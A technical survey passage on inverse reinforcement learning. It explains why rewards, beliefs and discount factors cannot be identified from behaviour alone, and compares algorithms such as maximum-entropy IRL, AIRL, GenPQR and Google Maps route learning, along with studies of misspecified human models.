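Economists who study sequential choices usually fix the decision rule. According to Rawat and Rust, they commonly assume that the agent maximises expected reward, given its beliefs about what each action will lead to. Even then, choices alone are not enough to determine the reward, the beliefs and the discount factor together, as Rust argued in 1994 and Magnac and Thesmar showed in more detail in 2002. A driver who never has the car serviced may hate spending the money, think that servicing does not prevent breakdowns, or not care about next year.

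The formula of Cao and colleagues for noisy optimisers, r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)], shows why. An observer can choose any discount factor γ and take the average E over any transition probabilities the agent might believe in, and the formula will still return a reward that produces the same choices.

Some predictions are the same for every combination of reward, beliefs and discount factor that could explain the agent's earlier choices. Take the two-state agent that stays or goes with equal probability, with a temperature of 1, and suppose someone unexpectedly offers it a bonus of 1 for leaving A, on this occasion only. Under every such combination, the bonus raises the value of going by 1 and changes nothing else. The odds of going therefore rise from 1:1 to e:1, and the agent leaves with probability 73%.

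With a permanent bonus, an agent with γ = 0 still leaves A 73% of the time, but an agent with γ = 0.9 that knows how the door works leaves only 63%, because it cannot earn the next bonus while it is in B. To predict the response, the observer therefore needs to know the agent's discount factor and beliefs, but not its exact reward, since the flat reward and the deposit reward both give 63%.

### Decision rules that are roughly right

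Most observers know an agent's decision rule only approximately. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out how far the agent may depart from the assumed rule before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. The weaker of its two standards requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true one, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

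An observer who assumes perfect optimisation has no margin for error under either standard. Assuming the Boltzmann rule leaves much more margin. This is the exp(Q/τ) rule with β = 1/τ and with Q calculated as if the agent acted optimally afterwards. It meets the weaker standard whenever the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. For example, if an agent takes the best action 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random, an observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule will misjudge how much worse the other actions are but will still find the best policy.

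Under the stronger standard, the observer may be wrong only about β, which sets how noisy the choices are. For the noisy optimiser of Cao and colleagues, which also values randomness for its own sake, the observer may likewise be wrong about the weight on randomness. In practice, the amount of noise matters much less than its direction. Someone who means to save but spends on most days fails even the weaker condition, and the observer will conclude that this person wants to spend.

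"Same or different" is a coarse standard, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, also measured how far apart two rewards are. Comparing the numbers directly would mislead, because 0.001R and −0.001R are almost equal but rank all policies in opposite orders. Their STARC distance first removes the differences that do not matter:

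1. Take all the rewards that differ from R only by potential shaping, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. Keep the smallest, measuring size by the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
2. Divide this reward by its size, so that scale no longer counts. If its size is zero, leave it as it is.
3. Do the same with the other reward, and take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

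The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A reward that rates all policies equally is 0.5 away from every reward that does not. The worst-case loss from optimising one reward in place of the other is small if and only if the distance between them is small.

In 2024 Skalse and Abate proved that even an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can leave the inferred reward about 0.5 away from the true one. They had presumed in 2022 that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward.

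A version of their example shows how this happens. An agent can go straight from a start to a finish or pass through a middle state, and it goes straight. Its discount factor is 0.90, but the observer thinks it is 0.91. One reward function that fits gives 1 for the direct route, 910 for entering the middle state and −1000 for leaving it. At 0.91 the detour is worth 910 − 910 = 0, so the direct route is better, as observed. At 0.90 the detour is worth 910 − 900 = 10, so it is better than the direct route the agent actually takes.

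Errors about the environment work in a similar way. Suppose a robot stepping right on a slippery floor is equally likely to land directly to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, and steps left slip the same way. One reward function gives 1 for landing anywhere on the right. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for either diagonal. On the left, each gives the same values with the signs reversed. A step right then averages 1 under both functions and a step left averages −1, so the robot behaves identically under both. On a dry floor, where it never lands on a diagonal, it steps right under the first function and left under the second.

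Errors in the observed policy can be even worse. An agent that picks one of two actions 50.1% of the time has the opposite preference from one that picks it 49.9% of the time, and the two are easily confused in a finite sample. Skalse and Abate prove that for any decision rule in which the policy varies continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small error in the policy can produce a distance close to 1 between the inferred and true rewards, which is almost a complete reversal.

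These theorems describe worst cases. A single bad reward is enough to prove them, so they don't show how often IRL goes wrong in practice. They do show that a good fit and a nearly correct model don't guarantee a good answer. The payments of 910 and −1000 look contrived, and their size causes the damage. If no payment exceeded 10 in magnitude, the error of 0.01 in the discount factor could change the value of the detour by at most 0.1, too little to outweigh the 1 for going straight. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the candidate rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward.

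### Can people's goals be inferred anyway?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the difficulty lies in modelling human mistakes. In his "easy goal inference problem", an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers even this problem wide open. A more accurate model of behaviour only leads to better imitation. Doing better than the person requires identifying which parts of the behaviour to discard as mistakes, and greater accuracy does not help with that.

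Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supports him, since their observer has the same complete table and can still justify any reward. They conclude that an observer must add "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational, and that observation cannot supply these. They compare this to Hume's argument that we cannot deduce what ought to be from what is.

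People infer one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. This is compatible with the theorem, and it suggests that an observer might get the missing assumptions from people. But agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because people with the same wrong assumption would also agree. An observer also can't settle the matter just by asking people what their goals are, because answers are behaviour too, and treating them as sincere and well informed is another normative assumption. According to a study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the order of the questions alone can change what people say about their own values.

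An observer might also look inside the agent. In their poker example, Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her hand is stronger, or she may want to flatter him and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. If Alice were a program, its code could show whether it estimates the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. The theorem doesn't cover this kind of evidence, because it concerns only policies. The observer would still need to know that a variable labelled "probability of winning" represents that probability, and brains have no labelled variables.

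A more modest reply is that a partial answer may be enough to act on. Christiano agrees for narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He doubts that this extends to designing a city or running a company. Rawat and Rust describe a large success in a narrow domain, where researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate travellers' preferences between routes and improved route quality by 16–24%.

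With no assumption about the planner, however, even a partial answer is impossible. Suppose a helper can press one of two buttons, one worth 1 to the person and the other −1, without knowing which is which. Pressing the wrong button leaves the person 2 worse off than pressing the right one. A coin toss gives an average loss of 1 whichever button is right, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general theorem of this kind. Whatever the helper does, some reward that fits the behaviour makes the loss at least half of the worst possible. In route planning, a partial answer is possible because of the assumption that drivers mostly choose routes they like. Skalse and Abate's Boltzmann result implies that this assumption can be quite rough if the aim is only to find the best policy in the same environment.

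### Assumptions that break the ties

An observer can tell whether the chess player wants to win or to lose by assuming only that he does better than chance at whichever he wants. If he beats an opponent who moves at random more often than another random player would, he wants to win. This works only because the observer has already narrowed the candidate goals to two.

The table gives an assumption for each result. Skalse and Abate proved that their two conditions on the agent's choices are necessary and sufficient when the observer uses the Boltzmann rule and knows the discount factor and transitions. The other assumptions are sufficient, but weaker ones might be enough.

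| What behaviour leaves open | Assumption that settles it | What the observer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the chess player wants to win or lose | He does better than chance at what he wants | Which of the two he wants |
| Which policy is best for an agent with an unknown decision rule | The agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | The best policy in that environment |
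| How the agent ranks all the other policies | The agent follows the Boltzmann rule, with any amount of noise | The ranking of all policies in that environment |
| Reward, beliefs and discount factor together | The observer knows the beliefs, the discount factor, the distribution of the hidden shocks and the reward of one action in each state | The rest of the reward |
| The reward, when the discount factor or transitions are slightly wrong | The reward contains no huge payments that nearly cancel | A reward close to the true one |
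| The reward, when the observed policy is slightly wrong | The agent is neither almost indifferent nor almost free of noise | A reward close to the true one |

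## Simulation: algorithms that recover rewards, and what model-free methods do without

Nobody can observe a real person's reward function directly, so there is nothing to check an inferred one against. In a simulation, the researcher chooses a reward, works out how an agent with that reward would behave, gives the behaviour to an algorithm and compares the reward it infers with the original. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* notes that, in studies of travel, testing a model on trips it has not seen measures only how well it predicts, and that testing whether it has recovered travellers' preferences requires an intervention or data generated from known parameters.

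The researcher also chooses the rule that the simulated agent follows, and it is usually the same rule that the algorithm assumes. Such tests therefore measure how well an algorithm does when its model of the demonstrator is right.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

Much later work builds on an algorithm by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who wanted to learn the route preferences of taxi drivers. They describe each path by its feature counts, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and take the reward to be a weighted sum of these counts. Abbeel and Ng had shown that an agent whose average feature counts match the demonstrator's earns the same reward, whatever the weights are. But many different mixtures of paths have the same averages. Ziebart and colleagues choose the mixture with the highest entropy, which is as spread out as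 the averages allow and so shows no preference that the features do not require. In a deterministic environment this gives

P(path) = exp(θ·f)/Z,

where f lists the path's feature counts, θ lists the weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e.

The formula comes from a principle for choosing among distributions, but it also works as a decision rule. It describes the noisy optimiser of Cao and colleagues with a temperature of one.

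The algorithm searches for the weights that make the demonstrated paths most probable. The gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights. It equals the demonstrator's average feature counts minus the expected counts under the model. If the drivers cover more motorway miles than the model predicts, the algorithm raises the weight on motorway miles.

1. Start with any weights.
2. Work backwards from the destination. For each state, add up exp(reward) over all the ways of continuing from there.
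3. Divide each action's share of that total by the whole, which gives the probability of the action.
4. Work forwards from the starting point with these probabilities, and add up the expected visits to each state.
5. Convert the visits into expected feature counts, subtract them from the demonstrated counts, and move the weights a little in the direction of the difference.
6. Return to step 2 until the difference vanishes.

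Steps 2 to 4 solve a complete planning problem, and the loop repeats them every time the weights change. In a deterministic environment, the likelihood has no local maxima below the global maximum, so the loop cannot get stuck at a suboptimal solution.

Rawat and Rust explain that when transitions are random, the entropy in the 2008 method includes the environment's randomness as well as the agent's, which biases the model towards taking risks. In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues replaced this measure with "causal entropy", which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices.

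### Two routes, one minute apart

Suppose a commuter has two routes to work, one a minute longer than the other, and takes the faster one on 73% of days. The model's only feature is the number of extra minutes, which averages 0.27 per trip. With a weight of zero, the model predicts an average of 0.50. The gradient is 0.27 − 0.50 = −0.23, so the weight falls until the predicted average is also 0.27, which happens at a weight of −1.

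This looks like a measurement of how much the commuter dislikes a minute's delay, but it depends on the temperature of one in the formula. More generally, if a minute costs the commuter w and β is the assumed rationality, or one divided by the temperature, then

P(faster route) = 1/(1 + exp(−βw)).

The commuter takes the faster route 73% of the time, which implies that βw = 1 but does not determine β or w separately. The commuter may hate delays (w = 10) but choose carelessly (β = 0.1), or hardly mind them (w = 0.1) but choose precisely (β = 10). Watching for more days would not show which is true. A second commuter who takes the faster route 88% of the time has βw = 2, and may dislike delays twice as much as the first or dislike them equally and choose with half as much noise.

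Ratios between weights do not have this problem. If the first commuter is equally likely to take a free road or a toll road that saves a minute for 50 cents, then a minute is worth 50 cents at any temperature. Ziebart and colleagues report their taxi results as ratios, converting every weight into seconds by fixing motorway driving at 65 miles per hour. Each additional road segment carries a penalty of 1.4 seconds, whatever its length.

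### Bayesian IRL

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, starts with a prior probability for every candidate reward. It multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed actions under each reward and draws samples from the result, which gives the observer a spread of plausible rewards instead of a single one. If the temperature is unknown in the commuter example, the spread runs along the curve βw = 1, and only the prior makes some points on it more probable than others. Rawat and Rust note that the maximum-margin method of Ng and Russell corresponds to picking the most probable reward under a particular prior, one that gives high probability to rewards that are zero almost everywhere.

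Bayesian IRL calculates the probability of an action with the Boltzmann rule, in which the agent chooses noisily now but values each option as if it would act perfectly afterwards. An example from Ziebart and colleagues shows how this differs from the maximum-entropy rule. Three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch before forking. Under the maximum-entropy rule, a driver takes each route a third of the time. The Boltzmann rule gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each, because the driver has only two options at A and they are equally good.

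Now suppose that real drivers do split evenly among the three routes. An observer using the maximum-entropy rule will conclude that the routes are equally good, while one using the Boltzmann rule will conclude that the separate route is worse by log 2, or 0.69, which is about 42 seconds if each minute of travel lowers the reward by 1. Ziebart and colleagues treat the Boltzmann rule's behaviour as a defect because the route with the highest reward may not be the most probable one. That is a good reason for a programmer to avoid the rule, but which observer is right depends on the drivers. A fork ahead benefits a driver who learns about traffic along the way, but not one who picks a direction at A without thinking about later junctions.

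The taxi data covered 25 drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. Ziebart and colleagues trained both models on a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the other 7,403. The maximum-entropy model's likeliest route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route actually driven, against 77.3% for the Boltzmann model and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The actual routes were typically about three times as probable under the maximum-entropy model as under the Boltzmann model. This is some evidence that the maximum-entropy model describes taxi drivers better, given the 22 road features in the model, but nobody knew the drivers' true reward functions.

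### The cost of repeated planning

Both methods need the full environment model and have to plan again for every reward they try. According to Rawat and Rust, one pass of the standard planning algorithm over n states and k actions takes on the order of kn² operations when any state can lead to any other. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. An arm with three joints has six variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and dividing each variable into 100 values gives a trillion states.

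In 1993, the economists Hotz and Miller avoided repeated planning by first estimating the policy directly from the data. If the reward is a weighted sum of K features, the observer then has to solve only K + 1 sets of linear equations, once, before searching for the weights. The weights are somewhat less precise, because errors in the estimated policy carry over into them. In its original form, the method still requires estimates of the transition probabilities.

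### Sampling and interaction in place of an environment model

Maximum-entropy IRL uses transition probabilities to calculate expected feature counts, but a researcher can estimate those counts from sampled trajectories instead. Relative-entropy IRL, which Boularias, Kober and Peters published in 2011, takes trajectories recorded under another, known policy and gives more weight to those that the current reward favours. A trajectory's probability is the product of the probabilities of the agent's choices and the environment's transitions. The transition probabilities are the same under any policy, so they cancel in the ratio of the trajectory's probabilities under two policies, and the observer doesn't need to know them.

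However, the recorded trajectories must include some that resemble the demonstrations, and these can be very rare. A policy that picks at random among five actions reproduces a given sequence of ten about once in ten million attempts. Guided cost learning (2016) reduces this problem by retraining the sampling policy as the reward improves. Rawat and Rust describe two other changes. One replaces the hand-picked features with a neural network. The other trains the policy for only a few steps between changes of reward, which avoids solving the whole planning problem each time. But the learner then has to try out its policies in the real environment or a simulator.

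Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), from the same year, trains two neural networks against each other. A discriminator estimates the probability D that a state and action came from the demonstrator and not from the learner's policy, and the policy trains to make D as high as possible. This is a good way of copying, but a poor way of finding a reward. The best discriminator is

D = d_E/(d_E + d_π),

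where d_E and d_π are the discounted frequencies with which the demonstrator and the policy visit a state and take an action there. Once the policy copies the demonstrator perfectly, D is one half for everything the demonstrator does, and a reward based on D is flat.

Before that point, D depends on both the transitions and the demonstrator's goal, because the visit frequencies depend on both. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" at test time. The ant trained by GAIL failed completely. With a reward learned by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), published in 2018, the ant developed a new crawling gait.

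AIRL gives the discriminator a fixed form, D = exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a|s)), with

f = g(s,a) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here g is meant to be the reward, and h absorbs potential shaping. When the policy matches the demonstrator and the discriminator can no longer distinguish them, f equals log π. With deterministic transitions, this rearranges to g = log π + h(s) − γh(s′), which is Cao and colleagues' formula with a temperature of one and h in place of v. AIRL's discriminator therefore has the noisy-optimiser assumption built in, and the ambiguity in the reward is the same.

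AIRL's inventors resolved the ambiguity by restricting the reward. They proved that AIRL recovers the true reward up to a constant if transitions are deterministic and both the true reward and g depend only on the state. If the true reward also depends on the action, the recovered reward can be badly wrong. In the two-state world, for example, AIRL would return the flat reward even if the agent had the deposit reward. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people reading serial fiction that resolves the ambiguity with an anchor instead. The study sets the reward to zero once a reader quits the series, which allows the reward for reading on to depend on the action.

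### One classification and a few regressions

Interaction is impossible when the observer has only old records. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) presents GenPQR, a method for this case. The records are triples of state, action and next state. The observer must also supply the discount factor and a normalisation, which consists of a reference policy μ and a function g(s) that gives the average reward in state s when μ chooses the action. In the special case where μ always picks the same action, that action is called an anchor action.

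1. Train a classifier to predict the action from the state. Let û(s,a) be the log of the probability it gives to action a.
2. Set Q(s,a) to zero everywhere.
3. For each recorded triple, compute a target y = û(s,a) − g(s) + γ Σ μ(a′|s′)Q(s′,a′), where the sum runs over the actions available in the next state.
4. Use regression to fit a new Q that predicts y from s and a.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until Q settles.
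6. Calculate the reward as r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ μ(a′|s)Q(s,a′) + g(s).

The method works because the log of the policy is a reward that fits the behaviour. Steps 2 to 6 find the one shaping term that gives this reward the required average in every state.

In the two-state world, let "stay" be the anchor, with its deposit values of −0.69 in A and 0.31 in B. The classifier gives û = −0.69 for every action in both states. The target for staying in A is −0.69 + 0.69 = 0 in every round. The target for staying in B starts at −0.69 − 0.31 = −1, and each later target is −1 plus 0.9 times the previous one, giving −1, −1.9, −2.71 and so on towards −10. The estimated reward for leaving A is 0.9 times the previous round's value for staying in B, minus 0.69. It approaches the correct value of −9.69, but it is only −5.4 after eight rounds and takes 50 to reach −9.6.

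These steps don't use transition probabilities, because step 3 uses the recorded next states instead. They still rely on a model of the demonstrator, since the log of a probability can serve as a reward only if the agent is a noisy optimiser. The temperature must also be known because, as in the commuter example, choices alone determine only the reward divided by the temperature.

The method also needs data in which every action sometimes occurs in every state, and the actions that μ favours should be common. The paper's error bound grows as the rarest action becomes rarer and as the discount factor approaches one. Rawat and Rust report, from work on another model-free estimator, that a method with a correct and fairly simple transition model makes better use of the data, but that this advantage disappears as the model becomes more complicated.

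### How well GenPQR recovers a known reward

The simulations in *Just Classification* use states with five continuous variables, five actions, deterministic transitions and a discount factor of 0.9. One action always has zero reward, and the methods receive this fact as their anchor. In the main comparison, each method learned from 1,000 ten-step trajectories, and the researchers repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. The table gives the average correlation between the estimated and true rewards.

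| Method | Correlation with the true reward |
|---|---|
| GenPQR, ordinary classifier, neural-network regression | 0.81 |
| GenPQR, AIRL's policy, neural-network regression | 0.72 |
| DeepPQR, an earlier anchor method, AIRL's policy | 0.69 |
| GenPQR, ordinary classifier, boosted-tree regression | 0.49 |
| Log of AIRL's policy used as the reward | 0.37 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.35 |
| AIRL's own state-only reward | −0.01 |

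AIRL's own reward and the reward in the second row come from the same AIRL policy, so they predict the agent's choices equally well. One has no relation to the true reward, while the other correlates with it at 0.72. This clearly shows that a method can copy an agent's behaviour well without recovering its reward. The comparison is not a fair test of AIRL under the conditions of its theorem, because the true reward here depends on the action. The figure for maximum-entropy IRL should also be read with caution, because the researchers used its estimated Q values as the reward, and Q values include expected future rewards.

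The simulated agents behaved very erratically. On a standard measure of prediction error, the average negative log probability of the actions taken, guessing uniformly among five actions would score log 5, or 1.609. AIRL's policy scored 1.608, and even the ordinary classifier scored 1.546. Erratic behaviour suits GenPQR in one respect, because the agents try every action often.

The choice of regression method mattered more than the choice between GenPQR and DeepPQR. With the same classifier, neural networks gave a correlation of 0.81 and boosted trees only 0.49. Replacing the ordinary classifier with AIRL, an adversarial method, made GenPQR take more than five times as long and lowered its correlation to 0.72.

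GenPQR's advantage over DeepPQR was clearer when the anchor action was rare, because DeepPQR learns part of its answer only from records of that action. With 200 trajectories and a rare anchor, the correlation was 0.66 for GenPQR and 0.46 for DeepPQR. With 40 actions instead of five, DeepPQR's mean squared error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

In a further experiment with 20 actions, the normalisation came from a second set of records, which contained states and noisy measurements of reward but no actions. A hospital, for example, might know how patients in each condition fared but not which treatment each one had. With 5,000 such trajectories, GenPQR's mean squared error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 using only the anchor. With the exact policy and average rewards, the error was 0.10. The extra records helped because they contained direct information about reward, which few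 observers of people or animals have.

A recovered reward can be useful even if it correlates poorly with the actual one. The paper proves that the log of the exact policy, used as a reward, gives the correct difference in value between any two policies as long as the transitions and discount factor stay the same. An observer needs the actual reward only to predict behaviour in a changed environment, or to say what the agent wants.

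### Unknown plant and unknown cost

Control theorists also study a model-free problem, in which the observer knows neither the plant nor the cost. In *A Convex Optimization Approach to Model-Free Inverse Optimal Control with Provable Convergence*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2025) consider a linear plant x′ = Ax + Bu and an agent that exactly minimises a quadratic cost. The observer records the states and the controls, which must vary enough to determine the agent's feedback law.

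Yu and colleagues' method first estimates the feedback law by least squares and obtains the combined motion of the plant and agent from the recorded rates of change. It then searches for a plant and a cost under which that law is optimal. A direct search is difficult because the unknowns multiply one another in the Riccati equation. The method replaces these products with new variables, which makes the problem convex, so every local solution is a global one. Yu and colleagues prove that, after k rounds, the error in the quantity their solver minimises is at most a constant times 1/k.

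They tested the new method on a simulated plant with three state variables and two controls, using eight seconds of movement. It took 19 rounds and 0.3 seconds, while a general-purpose method took 2,000 rounds and 98.4 seconds. The feedback law it recovered was off by about 0.0001, compared with 0.07 for the general-purpose method. In 100 trials with random plants and costs, the new method reproduced the trajectory more accurately in 72.

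Yu and colleagues chose the true cost in their main test, so they could have compared the recovered cost with it, but they checked only the feedback law and the trajectory. They say they aim to find any plant and cost that explain the behaviour, because many do. The earlier one-variable example shows how many. Suppose the observer sees u = −3x and x′ = −2x, and the agent minimises the total of qx² + u² in a plant x′ = ax + bu. All these combinations of a, b and q produce exactly that recording.

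| q, the weight on keeping x near zero | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 99 | −1.67 | 0.11 |

Any positive q fits the behaviour, given a suitable plant. An agent that cares a lot about x but has little influence over it behaves like one that cares much less and has more influence. The solver's convergence guarantee concerns how quickly it finds one of these explanations. To narrow them down, the observer would need to know something about the plant, such as the effect of one unit of control.

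### What each method assumes

| Method | Recorded signals | Environment model, or what replaces it | Decision rule | Candidate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy IRL | States and actions | Full model | Noisily optimal | Weighted sums of chosen features |
| Bayesian IRL | States and actions | Full model | Boltzmann | Those the prior allows |
| Relative-entropy IRL | Demonstrations and trajectories from another policy | Samples | Noisily optimal | Weighted sums of chosen features |
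| Guided cost learning | States and actions | Interaction | Noisily optimal | Functions a neural network can represent |
| GAIL | States and actions | Interaction | None for copying, noisily optimal for reading D as a reward | Functions a neural network can represent |
| AIRL | States, actions and next states | Interaction | Noisily optimal | Functions of the state alone, for the guarantee to hold |
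| GenPQR | States, actions and next states | Recorded transitions | Noisily optimal at a known temperature | Rewards with a given average in each state |
| Yu and colleagues' method | States and controls | A linear plant, fitted together with the cost | Exactly optimal | Quadratic costs |

All of these methods also assume that the agent's beliefs about the environment are correct. One that learns from recorded transitions, for example, treats the frequencies in the data as the agent's own expectations.

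### Google Maps

The Google Maps project, which Rawat and Rust call the largest published application of IRL, kept the environment model. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) uses a road network with 200 million states, and its model of each road includes predicted travel time, distance, surface and speed limit. The developers fitted the reward function to recorded trips. It has 360 million parameters, according to Rawat and Rust.

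The developers wanted to recover a reward rather than copy a policy because a policy needs different instructions for every destination, while a reward needs only one number for each move from one road segment to the next. They can calculate these numbers once and use a fast search to find the best route to any destination.

Planning for every possible destination after every change of reward would have been too slow, so they divided the world into regions and shortened the planning. Their algorithm assumes that a driver chooses noisily for the first H steps and then follows the best route to the destination. It becomes maximum-entropy IRL when H is unlimited, Bayesian IRL when H = 1, and a maximum-margin method when H = 0. H is therefore an assumption about drivers, though its purpose is to trade accuracy against computing time.

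The reported 16 to 24% improvement in "route quality" measures how often the predicted route exactly matches the driven one. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from 42.8% with a hand-designed cost function to 49.6%, a relative gain of 16%. The 24% gain was for two-wheelers in a selection of metropolitan areas. These are large gains on a hard test, since a route that differs by one side street counts as a miss.

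These gains are in prediction, however, and the decision rules predicted about equally well. In the metropolitan areas, the best versions of Bayesian IRL, maximum-entropy IRL and the new algorithm matched 49.9%, 50.1% and 50.3% of car trips. Checking predictions also does not detect potential shaping. Adding a penalty of 5 to every road into a town and a bonus of 5 to every road out would change no predicted route, but someone reading the reward as a list of what drivers dislike would conclude that they dislike entering the town.

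The trips also came from people using the app's active navigation. Some were probably following its directions, so their routes would reflect their trust in the app as well as their preferences. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that a reward that reproduces current behaviour may not predict the response to a toll or a road closure. A toll would be a particularly useful test because it would show how much drivers will pay to avoid a minute's delay.

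## Simulation: the cost of a wrong model of the demonstrator

The demonstrator model is wrong, for example, when drivers simply follow an app's directions. An observer may also be wrong about what the demonstrator knows, which actions are available, or how far ahead the demonstrator plans.

Suppose a woman walks twenty minutes to a library, finds it shut and walks home. An observer who assumes that she knew the opening hours will conclude that she likes walking. Or suppose a man eats in the office canteen ten days in a row because his employer doesn't let him leave the building. An observer who thinks he could have gone to the café across the road will infer that he strongly prefers canteen food, because ten canteen lunches in a row would have a probability of 1 in 1,024 if he liked both places equally.

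Long-term plans cause a subtler problem. Suppose a pianist practises scales for 99 days and gives a concert on the hundredth. In one model, she practises because she enjoys scales. This model assigns practice a probability of 99% every day, which leaves 1% for the concert. In a second model, she is correctly described as preparing for the concert, but her discipline is set too low, so practice has a probability of only 90% on each of the 99 days. Even if the second model assigns the concert 90%, her behaviour over the 100 days is about 140 times as probable under the model with the wrong goal as under the one with the right goal. An observer who picks the model that fits better will expect her to keep practising even if the concert is cancelled.

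A student who writes an essay on the last possible night misleads an observer in another way. If the essay is worth the effort and waiting has no benefit, a consistent planner would write it on the first day. An observer who assumes consistent planning therefore takes each idle day as evidence that she doesn't care, and has to attribute her work on the last night to chance. If the observer allows for procrastination, they can still believe that she cares.

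### When a known bias helps

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the effect of such biases on simulated agents. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state for a perfect planner:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′|s,a) [r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)].

Each bias changes one part of the equation.

| Bias | Change to the equation |
|---|---|
| Noise | A soft maximum replaces the maximum |
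| Illusion of control | The agent raises each transition probability to a power n and rescales, so a large n makes outcomes look certain |
| Optimism or pessimism | The agent gives too much probability to good outcomes or to bad ones |
| Distorted gains and losses | The agent feels the logarithm of each reward, and losses have a separate weight |
| Neglect of duration | The best moment of an experience counts, rather than the total |
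| Myopia | The agent uses a lower γ or plans only h steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | The agent discounts steeply at first and more gently later |

In the main test, the observer knew the agent's bias exactly. The agents acted in 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and two actions. After seeing 3, 15 or 30 steps, the observer had to infer which of 64 candidate rewards was the true one. The score was the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the observer's probability for the true reward. Lower scores are better, and an observer who gives all 64 candidates equal probability scores 4.16.

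With 30 steps, every bias except distorted gains and losses had at least one setting that gave better scores than rationality did. Chan and colleagues had expected the goals of perfectly rational agents to be the easiest to infer. Strong optimism gave the best scores, followed by the "illusion of control" with n = 0.1. Despite its name, this setting is the opposite of an illusion of control, because the agent treats outcomes as almost random.

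A biased agent's reward can be easier to infer because a rational agent may act the same way under many different rewards. In a driving simulation, Chan and colleagues used four reward settings that put different weights on speed. A driver that planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four. Drivers that planned three or five steps ahead merged when the weight on speed was low, but went off the road to overtake when it was high.

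| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Similarity of inferred and true reward weights (1 = same direction) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 |

The log losses come from Bayesian IRL and the similarities from a separate inverse optimal control method. Guessing evenly among the four rewards gives a log loss of 1.386. The loss for the driver who planned furthest ahead was close to that, so the observer learned almost nothing from this driver. The loss for the most short-sighted driver was 0.690, about what an observer would get by ruling out two rewards and guessing evenly between the other two.

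### When an unknown bias misleads

Chan and colleagues then had the observer assume that every agent was Boltzmann-rational, whatever its actual bias. This mistake harmed inference much more than any of the biases had when the observer knew about them. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior.

An observer can do worse than the prior by becoming confident in the wrong answer. With 64 candidates, an observer who favours a few wrong rewards and gives the true one a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9, compared with 4.16 for guessing. In one example, a short-sighted agent goes to a nearby reward because a larger one is beyond its planning horizon. The Boltzmann observer assumes the agent considered both, so it concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

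The observer could avoid most of this harm with an inexact model. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength often worked much better than the Boltzmann assumption. Even confusing two kinds of myopia, a low discount factor and a short planning horizon, gave better results than assuming no myopia. However, Chan and colleagues note that an observer still needs a precise model of the bias to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one.

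### How the error grows

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small error in the demonstrator model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any environment with continuous actions and any set of recorded actions, there is a demonstrator whose policy is arbitrarily close to the assumed one but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one.

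In their example, an agent picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ, also between 0 and 1, determines whether high or low numbers give more reward. The observer sees one choice, 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. But the agent may have a bias that makes it greatly overvalue a tiny interval around 1 if and only if θ is close to 0. The interval is so small that the bias hardly changes the agent's policy, yet the bias accounts for the only choice the observer saw.

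Nobody would expect a person to have a quirk at exactly the recorded actions, so Hong and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result. Let D be the average, over the states the demonstrator visits, of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's actual policy and the policy the observer's model predicts for the true reward. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of the action taken, and it is zero if the model is right. The result is

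expected squared error in θ ≤ 2D/c,

where c measures how sharply the log probability of an action falls as θ moves away from its best-fitting value. With unlimited data, the argument is short.

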